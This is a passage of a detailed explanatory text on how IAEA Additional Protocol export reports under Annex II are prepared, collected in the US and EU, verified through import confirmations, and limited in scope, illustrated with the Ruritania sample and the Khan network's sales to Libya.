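Electronic submission has made the updates easier to handle. The IAEA reported in 2025 that traffic through the State Declarations Portal had grown steadily since 2017. The Agency also uses the portal to send states acknowledgments and summaries of their declarations. Some information still arrives on paper, and in the year to June 2025 the Agency introduced software that reads these documents and reduces manual typing.

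In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These figures mostly describe inspections and don't include the number of declarations the Agency received.

Under the guidelines, a state normally owes seven declarations in the annual update, not counting its site declarations. As a rough estimate, if all 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in June 2025 followed this pattern, the Agency would receive 966 declarations, plus one for each site and any reports on waste. Many would contain little more than a header. According to the IAEA, 99 states with comprehensive agreements had small quantities protocols, which reduce the reporting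 and inspection duties of countries with little or no nuclear material. Countries with large nuclear programs probably account for most of what the Agency has to read.

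## Preparing the quarterly export report

The quarterly export report, due within 60 days of the quarter's end, lists the Annex II items that left the country during the quarter. Unlike the annual update, which revises entries from earlier declarations, each export report is separate from the ones before it, so a state doesn't normally have to return to an entry after sending it. The form is short, and most of the work is deciding which exports belong on it and getting the details from the companies that sold them.

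### Deciding whether an export is reportable

Most Annex II entries combine a physical description with a test of purpose, and a few also set a minimum quantity. Three entries from the IAEA's model protocol show how this works:

| Annex II entry | Physical description | Purpose | Minimum quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Deuterium and heavy water | More than one deuterium atom per 5,000 hydrogen atoms | For use in a nuclear reactor | More than 200 kg of deuterium to one country in any 12 months |
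| 2.2 Nuclear-grade graphite | Impurities below 5 parts per million "boron equivalent"; density above 1.50 g/cm³ | For use in a nuclear reactor | More than 30 metric tons to one country in any 12 months |
| 5.1.1(b) Centrifuge rotor tubes | Walls up to 12 mm thick; diameter of 75 to 400 mm; a listed high-strength material | "Especially designed or prepared" as rotor tubes | None |

Graphite and heavy water can slow the neutrons in a reactor, which helps keep the chain reaction going. The graphite entry expresses all impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb the same number of neutrons. For heavy water, the minimum deuterium concentration excludes little more than ordinary water, which has roughly one deuterium atom for every 6,400 hydrogen atoms. The limit of 200 kilograms applies to the deuterium alone, so officials also have to convert the quantity. Deuterium makes up about a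 fifth of the mass of pure heavy water, so the limit corresponds to about one metric ton of heavy water.

Both materials have uses outside reactors, and under Annex II the exporting government determines whether graphite is for a reactor. Suppose Ruritania sells 40 tons of very pure graphite to a foreign maker of furnace parts. The graphite meets the conditions on purity, density and quantity, but the government doesn't report the sale if it is satisfied that the graphite will go into furnaces. Annex I has no such exception. Ruritania must declare the factory regardless of how customers use the graphite, so the Agency may know the scale of production without knowing about all the exports. Rosenthal and colleagues record that a draft of Annex I that Canada proposed in January 1997 covered only graphite "for nuclear reactor use", but the final text omits those words.

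These limits apply to any period of 12 months, while the limits for unrefined uranium and thorium in the annual declaration apply to a year's trade. If Ruritania sends a country 20 tons of graphite for its reactors in November and 15 tons in February, Ruritania has exceeded the limit, even though it sent no more than 20 tons in either calendar year. The February shipment belongs in the first-quarter report. The IAEA's 2004 guidelines don't specify whether Ruritania must also report the November shipment. Reporting both seems safer, since a state can add to its declarations at any time. Either way, the government needs records of small shipments, as it does for unrefined uranium.

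The entry for zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, has a slightly different limit of 500 kilograms in any 12 months. It doesn't mention individual recipient countries, so officials who follow the wording would add up exports to all countries.

Rotor tubes have no minimum quantity, so a state must report the export of even one. The rotor is the spinning part of a centrifuge. Its wall typically moves at 300 meters per second or more, so it has to be very strong for its weight. Annex II therefore sets minimum strengths for the aluminum alloys, steels and fiber composites it covers. However, a tube can meet all these specifications without being reportable. Suppose a Ruritanian company exports 500 tubes of strong aluminum alloy, each 100 millimeters wide with walls 3 millimeters thick. The tubes are reportable if the company made them to a centrifuge designer's drawings, but identical tubes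 made for hydraulic machinery are not.

Measuring the tubes can't show whether they were "especially designed or prepared", and the protocol's definitions don't include that phrase. An official has to look at the drawings, the order and the customer. According to a note in Annex II, many of a centrifuge's stationary parts are fairly easy to make from ordinary materials, but an enrichment plant needs large numbers of them, so the size of an order can also indicate what the parts are for.

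### Ruritania's lasers and graphite

Ruritania's first export report covers 30 April to 30 June 2001. The government prepares it on 11 August, 18 days before the deadline. In the IAEA's sample, it has two entries, both for sales to the imaginary country of Exportania:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex II paragraph | 5.7.13 | 2.2 |
| Identity | Copper vapor lasers made by Central Laser Systems, Inc., Pointsmore; serial numbers LC-300291, LC-200356 and LC-500992 | Nuclear-grade graphite made by United Carbon, Inc., Centerville; less than 4 parts per million boron equivalent; density 1.63 g/cm³ |
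| Quantity | 3 items | 34 tonnes |
| Place of intended use | Lasers Limited, Dedam, Exportania | Western Reactor Products, Carbondale, Exportania |
| Export date | 15 May 2001 | 1 June 2001 |

The first field is the full paragraph number, such as 5.1.1(b) for rotor tubes or 5.7.13 in the list's section on laser enrichment. Analysts can use this number to group similar exports from different countries even if the companies describe their products differently.

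Depending on the item, the identity field can include dimensions, capacity, throughput, construction material, serial numbers, and the manufacturer's name and address. An inspector who later found one of the lasers could use its serial number to match it to this report. The graphite entry has no serial numbers, so an inspector would have to rely on its properties and manufacturer.

The state reports equipment by number of items and material by weight. The three lasers share an entry because they are the same type and went to the same place. If one had gone to a different company, it would have needed its own entry.

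The place of intended use field gives the name and address of the organization that will use the item. This may be the hardest field for an exporter to fill in, because the exporter knows the buyer but not always the user. The sample entry doesn't show whether Lasers Limited will use the lasers itself or resell them. If it sells them to another company in Exportania, the address in Ruritania's report will be wrong, and the sale won't trigger a new export report because the lasers haven't left the country. The Agency could find out by asking Exportania to confirm the import.

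The export date must be a single day, either when the goods left or when the government believes they left. The report covers actual shipments, so a government can't simply copy the dates from export licenses. If one date isn't enough, for instance because a large machine left in several consignments, the government explains this in the comments. The lasers left on 15 May and the report was due on 29 August, so the Agency could have waited 106 days to hear about them.

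Ruritania exports nothing on the list in the third quarter of 2001, so it sends a report for that quarter with "Nothing to declare" in the header and an empty table.

The fourth-quarter report contains another graphite shipment, 21 tonnes for Western Reactor Products on 20 November. On its own, this shipment would be below the 30-tonne limit, but with the 34 tonnes from June it brings the total for Exportania to 55 tonnes in less than six months, so Ruritania has to report it. An official who looked only at fourth-quarter sales would have left it out.

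A state that also takes part in the voluntary reporting scheme doesn't have to report these exports again there. The Agency still welcomes voluntary reports of information that the protocol doesn't require.

### Collecting the data in the United States

A government usually has to get this information from private companies. The United States requires exporters to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. BIS keeps a national database, which also includes reports from companies regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The two agencies explained the system to companies in a 2008 draft of the *Report Handbook for Locations*.

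An exporter fills in three kinds of form. On AP-1, a company official certifies that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. AP-2 gives the company's location and contacts. The company completes a separate AP-13 for each export. The boxes on AP-13 closely follow the IAEA's fields, so government officials can transfer the answers with little rewriting.

In the box for the buyer, the exporter is supposed to enter the name of the importing company and the address where the item will be used. If the importer is a dealer, the name and the address may belong to different organizations. The exporter can explain this on a continuation form, but an exporter in a hurry may just enter the dealer's address.

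Companies must submit their export reports within 15 days of the end of each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The government then has about 45 days to check the forms and prepare its own report to the IAEA. If Ruritania used the same deadlines, United Carbon would report its June shipment by 15 July, and officials would have until 29 August to ask about the customer or the purity of the graphite. A company that later finds a mistake has 30 days to send an amended report.

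Under the handbook, a company that has exported nothing on the list doesn't have to file an export report. The United States must tell the IAEA when there were no listed exports in a quarter, but it doesn't ask its companies to confirm that they had none. If no forms arrive, a company may have forgotten to report, but officials can check other records because the NRC also licenses exports of nuclear equipment. A country without such records would have more trouble supporting a declaration that says "Nothing to declare".

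The paperwork for companies appears modest. The handbook estimated that about 129 companies and other organizations would have to report under the protocol, taking a total of 3,357 hours a year at a cost of $139,142, or about 26 hours and $1,080 each. These figures cover all the protocol's forms, including those on research, mining and manufacturing, so the export reports account for only part of the time and cost. The agencies also made these estimates before companies had used the forms.

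The forms have changed little since they were first approved in October 2008. OMB.report's *Additional Protocol Report Forms*, a record of federal approvals for government paperwork, lists one revision in 2011 and four extensions without change, the latest in December 2023. Such approvals last at most three years, so another renewal is due around the end of 2026. Companies on the site of a nuclear facility that the IAEA has selected for inspection use a parallel set of forms. Their export form is AP-M, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites*.

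### The European Union's split system

The European Union has its own safeguards system, Euratom, under which nuclear operators report directly to the European Commission. Its rules changed on 6 July 2025, when *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced a regulation from 2005. The regulation phases in new forms. Operators have used the new site description form since 16 December 2025, in time for the site updates due on 1 April 2026. Most of the old forms for reporting nuclear material remain in use until 16 October 2028.

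The regulation requires an operator to notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing more than one kilogram of plutonium or ten tons of natural uranium for export to a country outside the EU. Smaller shipments to the same country also require notice if they add up to more than this in 12 months.

The current Euratom safeguards regulation has no form for reporting the export of equipment such as a centrifuge rotor or a reactor pump. Its article on international obligations links three requirements to the Additional Protocol: site descriptions, advance notice of waste processing, and reports of waste that has moved. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005), which it replaced, mentioned the same three in its preamble. The Commission therefore seems to leave reports of equipment exports to national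 governments, which already license such sales.

An American exporter uses one reporting system wherever its factories are, while a European company with factories in two member states may have to follow two sets of national rules. The split also means that the Commission learns of a uranium export before it ships, but the IAEA may not learn of an export of enrichment equipment until months afterward.

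### Where the list came from

The Annex II list began as a tool for controlling trade. Two groups of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had drawn up lists of equipment that their members would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards. People call these "trigger lists" because a sale triggers the demand for safeguards. In 1992, the Agency's staff proposed a system for reporting exports and attached a list based on these trigger lists.

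The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did not want to appear to endorse it. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the coalition obtained several clarifications before the Board accepted the reporting scheme in February 1993. Reporting would be voluntary, and the Agency would not verify it. Using the suppliers' list would not imply approval of the suppliers or their work, and later changes to the list would apply to the scheme only if the Board approved them.

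Because of the last condition, the two lists can come to differ. The suppliers can revise their own list when technology changes, but the Agency's list stays the same until the Board amends it. The Board amended the voluntary scheme's list before that list became Annex II in 1997.

Committee 24, which negotiated the protocol, spent little time on Annex II. In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a 2022 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew recounts that Richard Hooper, an IAEA director, argued that no other list had been discussed by so many experts at such length and in such detail. Germany's representative doubted that the Board would want anyone to spend years going over it again. Adopting the existing list spared the committee a long technical negotiation, but it also meant that a list written to decide which sales need safeguards would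 determine what the Agency learned about trade.

The committee argued much more about Annex I, the list of manufacturing activities, especially about dual-use materials. An early draft included the production of beryllium, boron-10, enriched lithium and tritium. Beryllium reflects neutrons in a reactor, boron-10 absorbs them in control rods, and tritium increases the power of some nuclear weapons. Japan wanted to delete lithium and tritium. It argued that they matter for hydrogen bombs, which a country can't build without first having an atomic bomb, so safeguards that prevented the atomic bomb would be enough. The next draft omitted enriched lithium. The list Canada proposed in January 1997 also left out the other three, and they are not in the final Annex I.

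Germany made a more practical argument against a US proposal to include machines for enriching light elements if someone could adapt them for uranium. It said governments could not be expected to recognize every non-nuclear technology with that potential. This is a serious problem for a reporting system that depends on exporters and licensing officials, who can identify a centrifuge rotor more easily than a general-purpose machine that might help to make one. But if the list is limited to easily recognized items, a country could import machine tools, vacuum equipment and strong metals for a secret enrichment plant without any of them appearing in an export report.

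Annex II never contained the four materials from the Annex I draft, because the list the committee adopted for it covered only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. But the committee rejected proposals to put that phrase in the annex's title. Mayhew concludes that the Board could still add dual-use goods to either annex.

### Gaps in the list

The Vienna Center studied the annexes in 2021 and 2022. It considered 38 technologies that they did not cover, or did not cover well, and published case studies of 12. Three concern Annex I: particle accelerators that drive nuclear reactions, "breeding blankets" that can produce new nuclear material, and tritium extraction. The other nine concern Annex II:

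| Technology | Problem with Annex II |
|---|---|
| Heavy-water upgrading systems | Covers equipment for producing heavy water, but not for upgrading it |
| Ammonia synthesis converters | Omits them, although it covers the other specialized equipment for common heavy-water processes |
| Equipment for making reactor fuel | Gives a general description but names no specific equipment |
| Systems for making uranium tetrachloride | Omits them, although electromagnetic enrichment uses this compound |
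| Electrorefiners | Concentrates on an older reprocessing method called Purex |
| Neutron measurement systems | Omits those that control the process in a reprocessing plant |
| Shut-off and control valves | Does not explicitly include those for centrifuge plants |
| Primary coolant pumps and circulators | Omits circulators and refers to an outdated standard for pumps |
| Zero-energy reactors | Exempts reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year |

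Not all these gaps come from technical progress, although Mayhew presents the study as a response to 25 years of it. Electromagnetic enrichment dates from the 1940s, and heavy-water production was well established when the suppliers wrote their lists. Leaving out the valves also looks like an oversight, because Annex II covers similar valves for gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method. Electrorefiners are a better example of a gap caused by progress, since they are used in newer reprocessing methods that have become more important.

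The exemption for zero-energy reactors also applies to graphite and heavy water for use in them, because the list's entries for those materials rely on the same definition of a reactor.

The pump entry shows how a technical detail can become outdated. According to a note, the entry includes pumps certified to "NC-1 or equivalent standards". NC-1is an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, and Mayhew warns that companies might leave out pumps certified under newer codes or report pumps unnecessarily. The risk of omission may be limited, because the entry's main text covers any pump especially designed or prepared to circulate a reactor's primary coolant, whatever its certification. An exporter who worked only from the note could still leave out a pump that should be reported.

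Experts would have to fix such entries with either detailed specifications, which help companies decide what to report but go out of date, or broad descriptions, which last longer but leave more to exporters' judgment. Under the broad fuel-making entry, a manufacturer of welding machines already has to decide whether a particular machine "seals the nuclear material within the cladding", which is one of the entry's two tests.

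A revision could also shorten the list. Nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and Mayhew suggests that experts might no longer find reports on it useful. If graphite were removed, Ruritania would have had only the lasers to report in its first quarter.

The study was meant to persuade the Board to convene experts, and it did not recommend particular additions. Mayhew does not estimate how much trade goes unreported because of these gaps, so it is hard to judge how urgent a revision is.

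### Why nobody had amended it by 2022

The protocol's drafters expected the lists to change, but they disagreed about who should approve the changes. Spain wanted approval from both the Board and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA member states. Egypt wanted each state to approve changes for itself. Others thought involving the General Conference would cause unnecessary delay. The committee agreed that the Board would decide, with advice from a group of experts open to every member state. An amendment would then apply to all existing protocols without a new round of ratification.

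This is a fairly simple procedure for changing an international agreement, yet by 2022 the Board had never used it. Mayhew thinks an attempt could fail if it became political. Committee 25, an earlier effort to strengthen safeguards, met from 2005 to 2007, and Mayhew attributes its failure partly to political motives that were present from the start. Experts would also have to keep governments informed throughout, because Board members are unlikely to accept technical recommendations that their governments haven't seen. Mayhew adds that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political using it will seem, and therefore recommends regular reviews.

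An amendment would also create work for national governments. The American handbook, for example, reproduces the Annex II list in a supplement so that exporters can look up their products. Governments with similar documents would have to revise them and inform exporters during the four months before the change took effect.

The EU's experience shows that regular reviews are possible, at least within a smaller group of countries. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 Euratom regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective, mainly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed (European Commission, 2025). The Commission proposed a revision in 2023, and the new regulation took effect in 2025. It requires another evaluation within ten years. The Additional Protocol sets no date for reviewing either of its annexes.

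## How the Agency checks the reports, and what they miss

An export report gives the Agency one government's account of a sale. The Agency can compare this account with other information at its headquarters and ask the importing state to confirm it. If the Agency finds a discrepancy, it may be able to send inspectors to where the goods should be.

### Three lasers in Exportania

Ruritania's first report lists three lasers shipped to Lasers Limited, a company in Exportania, on 15 May 2001. Suppose Exportania has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

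An analyst at the Agency begins by comparing the sale with Exportania's declared nuclear program. The lasers are on Annex II because of their use in enrichment. The sale makes sense if Exportania has declared a laser enrichment laboratory at the same address, but if it has declared no enrichment research at all, the analyst has reason to ask what the lasers are for. Quantities can raise questions too. Ruritania also reported selling Exportania 55 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite in 2001, which would be puzzling if all of Exportania's reactors used ordinary water to slow neutrons. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert panel, points out that such comparisons may show that a state is buying or making more than its declared program needs.

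Analysts also look for exports that are missing from the reports. *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* (Mead) follows Malin Ardhammar, who compares quantities, dates, names and addresses in state declarations with trade databases and industry websites. If public trade records point to a nuclear-related export that the seller's government hasn't reported, the Agency has an inconsistency to resolve. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes two kinds of letter the Agency can send. Under Article 2.c, it can ask a state to expand on or clarify something it has already declared, so it could ask Ruritania for more detail about the lasers. Under Article 4.d, it can ask a state to help resolve a question or inconsistency.

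The Agency can also ask Exportania for an import confirmation. Under the IAEA's 2004 guidelines, the request names the exporting state and repeats that state's description of the goods, their quantity and their intended place of use. Exportania has 60 days to reply. It fills in the same form that exporters use, but gives the date the goods arrived. If they never arrived, it writes "not received".

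If the Agency received Ruritania's report on the due date, 29 August, and wrote to Exportania the same day, the answer would be due on 28 October, 166 days after the lasers left. For an export on the first day of a quarter, the two deadlines can put the answer about 210 days after the export, not counting any time the analyst needs to notice something to ask about.

Exportania's officials may need most of their 60 days because they may never have heard of the sale. An exporting state doesn't have to tell the importing state what it has reported to the Agency, although Rosenthal and colleagues note that doing so would make confirmation easier. In 1992, when the Board was discussing an earlier proposal, the European Community warned that many countries did not license imports of equipment. Officials in such a country would have to find Lasers Limited and ask what it had bought.

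### Why access depends on the confirmation

Inspectors aren't entitled to visit Lasers Limited just because Ruritania's export report gives its address. Article 5.b of the IAEA's model protocol covers access to locations that a state has itself identified under certain provisions, including the one for import confirmations (Article 2.a.(ix)(b)) but not the one for export reports (Article 2.a.(ix)(a)). Once Exportania confirms that the lasers are at 10 Bufort, Dedam, it must give inspectors access to that address if a question remains.

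The guidelines therefore call for a reply specific enough to support a request for access. If Exportania wrote only that the lasers had arrived and were in use, its reply would confirm the sale but not identify a building for inspectors to visit.

In the guidelines' example, a confirmation hardly affects inspectors' access. Ruritania confirms that it received 24 control rods from the imaginary country of Industralia on 1 November 2001, and that they are at its power reactor. Inspectors can already visit the reactor because it is on a declared nuclear site. Lasers Limited, however, may not appear anywhere in Exportania's declarations, so the confirmation could be what gives inspectors access to it.

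At Lasers Limited, inspectors could look around, use radiation detectors, take environmental samples and examine relevant production and shipping records. The records might be the most useful, because if the company has resold the lasers, an invoice could show who bought them.

Without a usable confirmation, the Agency can still use Article 5.c, which lets it choose any location in the country. Such a visit starts with environmental sampling, usually by wiping surfaces to pick up traces of nuclear material. These samples would reveal little about new lasers that had never been near uranium. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the sample results don't resolve the question, and the protocol does not list shipping records among what they may then examine.

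If Ruritania answers "not received", it contradicts the exporter's report, but it isn't necessarily lying. The shipment may have gone missing, or a dealer may have given Ruritania a false destination. The Agency could ask Ruritania for the shipping details, ask Exportania to help explain the contradiction, or request sampling at the address.

The Agency must give the state a chance to explain before requesting a visit to resolve a question, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it can't draw conclusions until the state has had that chance. A state that is "unable" to let inspectors into a location under Article 5.b must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency in some other way. The protocol has no such exception for buildings on nuclear sites.

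### "Mechanistically or systematically"

Article 4 forbids the Agency to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The phrase reflects a complaint about older safeguards. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors check nuclear material area by area and draw a conclusion for each area, usually every year. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, some governments, perhaps most, felt that the Agency sometimes did this without considering whether a check was needed. They also worried about visits to private companies that had never dealt with nuclear regulators.

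Japan wanted to allow visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. The United States, Australia and others argued that this would defeat the purpose of visiting nuclear sites, where Iraq had hidden some of its work. The compromise allowed selective visits to nuclear sites and other places with declared nuclear material. Visits elsewhere, including to addresses from import confirmations, required a question or inconsistency to resolve.

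Committee 24 never defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegations did not understand the difference between them. It also did not agree on what counts as a question or an inconsistency. Brazil wanted to allow visits only for a "significant" inconsistency, but the committee left that word out so that a state could not refuse a visit by arguing that an inconsistency was minor. The Agency's staff decide whether there is a question, after consulting the state as far as practical.

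The ban appears in an article about access, so it seems to limit visits more than comparisons on paper. Goodman and Stern report that Agency analysts cross-check states' export and import declarations. But they often have little to compare. Two countries with comprehensive agreements both report any transfer of nuclear material between them, and the Agency matches the reports. But when a centrifuge rotor moves between two countries with protocols, only the exporter reports it unless the Agency asks the importer.

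The Agency can therefore miss false reports that look plausible. Suppose a Ruritanian dealer tells its government that it is shipping graphite to Western Reactor Products, a real customer with a declared need for it, but then sends the graphite to someone else in Exportania. Ruritania reports the sale in good faith. The report fits Exportania's declared program, so the analyst has no reason to ask about it.

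Random checks would reduce this problem. If the Agency requested confirmation of 5 percent of exports, chosen at random, a dealer who misreported 20 shipments would have about a 64 percent chance of facing at least one check. Article 2 does not require the Agency to give a reason for requesting confirmation, so it could arguably do this already, although its guidelines describe such requests as a response to questions. The committee rejected random selection for visits, however. Germany had suggested choosing locations on sites by random sampling, but the United States objected that this contradicted the idea of selective access.

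### What the reports leave out

Even if every government reported honestly, the annual updates and quarterly reports together would leave large gaps.

Export reports don't cover equipment that stays in the country where it was made. The annual update covers some of this production, but gives only the scale of operations at each factory. If Rotating Machines makes 120 centrifuges in a year, Ruritania has to declare roughly that figure, but not which building the centrifuges went to. Reactor coolant pumps are on Annex II, but making them is not an Annex I activity, so the Agency gets no production figure for them. A 1992 proposal would have required states to declare their stocks of such equipment, but the Agency's staff soon dropped it.

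Imported equipment is just as hard to follow after it arrives, because nobody has to tell the Agency if the buyer scraps it or resells it within the country. An import confirmation gives the equipment's location at the time of the reply and is not updated annually, so it can soon be out of date.

Some sales cross a border without any report because the exporting state has no protocol. What the Agency learns depends on both countries:

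| Exporting state | Importing state | What the protocol provides |
|---|---|---|
| Has a protocol | Has a protocol | An export report, a confirmation on request, and possible access |
| Has a protocol | No protocol | An export report, but no duty to confirm it or give access under Article 5.b |
| No protocol | Has a protocol | No export report; a confirmation only if the exporter has told the Agency about the sale in some other way |
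| No protocol | No protocol | Nothing |

An export report can be especially valuable when only the exporting country has a protocol. Goodman and Stern point out that the Agency can learn something from it about the importing country that it might not learn otherwise.

Where only the importer has an Additional Protocol, the Agency's rights depend on a correction to the model text. Under the version printed in September 1997, an importing state was to confirm information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above", which meant a report under the protocol. The corrected version refers to information that "another State" has provided about the export, with no mention of paragraph (a). Read literally, this would let the Agency request confirmation of a sale that the exporter had reported voluntarily. Such requests may be rare, because Goodman and Stern note that few states had submitted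 voluntary reports, although 35 states and the EU had committed to the scheme by the end of 2022.

Export reports also leave out dual-use goods. The Agency's investigation in Iraq after 1991 showed that the country's secret program had relied on imports of ordinary industrial equipment as well as specialized nuclear items. A flow-forming machine, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes, can make centrifuge rotors or parts for other industries. A state's annual update must include a factory that makes rotors with such a machine, but its export reports need not include sales of the machine itself. They need not include centrifuge drawings either. Sevini and colleagues note that the suppliers' list has covered technology since before the protocol existed, while Annex II covers only equipment and materials.

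Governments also leave out items they should report. According to Sevini and colleagues, governments sometimes assume that parts of a larger plant don't need to be declared, or that a component doesn't count because it is going to a laboratory or a pilot project. Better guidance could prevent some of these honest mistakes.

Smugglers are a harder problem because they hide their sales from the government that would have to report them. In *Unfair Trade* (2009), Tarvainen, who then headed the Agency's trade analysis unit, gives the example of free-trade zones, where governments may exercise very little control over what passes through. He adds that a government involved in undeclared nuclear work will not report it.

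### The Khan network's sales to Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a purchasing network in the 1970s to supply his country's centrifuge program. He and his associates later used it to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya's involvement became public in December 2003, when its government announced that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons program.

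An IAEA report on Libya listed 13 countries in which the network had operated, according to Asharq Al-Awsat: Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Germany, Spain, Italy, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. In July 2004, an Agency spokesman said that about 20 companies were implicated in supplying the black market, according to Dawn's *IAEA says 20 firms engaged in illicit sales*. Of the 13 countries, only Japan, Turkey and South Africa had an Additional Protocol in force when Libya made its announcement. Libya didn't have one, so it had no duty to confirm imports.

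The main supplies show how little a quarterly export report would have covered at the time:

| Supply | Would an export report have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Complete centrifuges of an early Pakistani design, delivered in 1997 | No. Pakistan had no protocol. |
| Centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and sent through Dubai | No. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a protocol. |
| Electrical equipment for centrifuges, made in Turkey and sent through Dubai | Possibly, from 2001, if Turkish officials had known what it was for. |
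| Piping and other equipment to feed uranium gas through the plant, built in South Africa | No. Police seized it in 2004, before anyone had exported it. |
| Machine tools and measuring machines for making centrifuge parts | No. These were dual-use goods. |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | No. States report nuclear material separately, under their safeguards agreements. |
| Centrifuge drawings and nuclear weapon designs | No. Annex II does not cover information. |

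The Malaysian centrifuge parts are the best argument for wider membership of the protocol. A factory near Kuala Lumpur sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003, some of them were on a ship bound for Libya when Western governments had it diverted to Italy. With a protocol, Malaysia would have had to report the December consignment by 1 March 2003, seven months before the interception. The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment program, so a delivery of centrifuge parts to a trading company in Dubai would have stood out immediately.

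But this assumes that the Malaysian government knew what the parts were. The manufacturer said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. If it had told its government the same thing, officials would have had no obvious reason to put them in an export report. The protocol could have warned the Agency about the export only if Malaysia had already recognized what the parts were.

South Africa's protocol had been in force since 2002, but neither report had to include the system that a company there spent years building, which filled 11 shipping containers. No export report was due because the equipment never left the country. Annex I covers the manufacture of centrifuge rotors and the assembly of centrifuges, but not the pipework around them, so South Africa didn't have to declare the work in its annual update either.

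Information was the easiest thing for the network to move. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA found that much of the sensitive information, including information about weapon design, was in electronic form. A customer could copy these files without a shipment, and an inventory of equipment would not show the copying.

Tarvainen writes that the Agency had detected weak indications in Libya before 2003 but did not clearly understand whether they mattered. Export reports from more countries might have helped the Agency interpret them. For most items in the table, though, it would have needed a different kind of information.

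### Looking for purchases instead of declarations

In November 2004, the Agency set up a unit to analyze covert nuclear trade and keep a permanent record of what it learned about procurement networks. Tarvainen says that declarations under safeguards agreements do not provide the type of data needed for this work. A declaration describes a completed sale that a government knows about and recognizes as nuclear, while an analyst looking for a smuggling network wants to know who tried to buy something, through which company, and who turned them down.

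The Agency therefore started a procurement outreach program in 2006, which asks governments and companies to share suspicious enquiries and refused export licenses. The outreach is based on the assumption that a country with a secret program will have to buy some sensitive goods on the open market and will leave traces. By the end of 2007, the Agency had contacted about 20 states, and several were providing information by 2009. Participation is voluntary. The Agency's staff had asked Committee 25 to propose that the Board invite all member states to share such information, but the committee did not agree on any recommendations. In 2009, the Agency did not regularly receive data on exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had refused.

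Export reports list only sales that went ahead, so they leave out refused orders, which can be better clues than completed sales. If a company turns down an order for 500 rotor tubes, that quarter's export report will not mention it, and the buyer may try another supplier. If both suppliers tell the Agency about the enquiries, an analyst can connect them.

Customs statistics can fill other gaps, including some trade by countries without a protocol. Mead reports that Agency analysts regularly monitor trade in various forms of uranium and in reactor parts. They look case by case at other products, such as lasers, carbon fiber and mass spectrometers, which measure the isotopes in a sample. But customs codes describe broad groups of goods. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* ranks the codes by the estimated likelihood that trade under each one is relevant to nuclear activities. An analyst can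 use such a ranking to decide where to look, but a jump in a country's imports under one code may still have nothing to do with nuclear work.

### How useful the export reports have been

Most of the published evidence comes from people who work with the reports or for the governments that send them, and it contains few numbers. Goodman, of the US State Department, and Stern, of Brookhaven National Laboratory, write that cross-checking has been useful for finding anomalies and starting investigations. The Agency has sometimes combined reported exports with other trade data to work out when an activity started or stopped, and in some cases the timeline contradicted what it had heard from other sources. This is the most specific evidence of a benefit, but Goodman and Stern don't name the countries, say how many cases there were, or distinguish what the export reports contributed from what the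 other data did.

Papers by Agency staff describe a less dramatic use of trade data, which is to help judge what equipment and skills a country already has. The Agency uses that judgment to estimate how long the country would take to produce material for a weapon by each technically plausible route. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021) explains that these estimates influence the type, intensity and frequency of safeguards activities. If export reports show that a country has bought equipment that would shorten one of these routes, the Agency may inspect more often even though nobody has broken a rule, a benefit that a count of violations would miss.

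A symposium paper by Sevini, Idinger and colleagues, from the European Commission, the Agency and Argonne National Laboratory, explains how the reports contribute to the Agency's analysis. It also suggests that export-licensing information beyond what the protocol provides would be valuable if states volunteered it.

No public evaluation shows how many undeclared activities the export reports have helped to reveal. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018), a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, examines the protocol as a whole. There are also no published totals for the import confirmations the Agency requests, the replies that contradict an exporter, or the visits that follow. An outsider therefore can't tell whether contradictions are rare because governments report accurately or because the Agency seldom requests confirmation.

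## Why exports were reported quarterly and sites annually

On average, the Agency waits about three and a half months for a report of a listed export and more than ten months for a report of a new building on a nuclear site. The draft protocol that its staff gave to negotiators in 1996 put both on the same annual schedule. The quarterly schedule for exports was added during the Committee 24 negotiations, and the reasons for it are only partly on record.

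### How long the Agency waits

Suppose events happen evenly through the year and every government reports on the last permitted day. The reporting lag is then the wait until the period ends plus the time the government has to prepare its report.

| | Average wait for the period to end | Time to prepare | Average lag | Shortest and longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual update | 182 days | 135 days | 317 days | 135 and 499 days |
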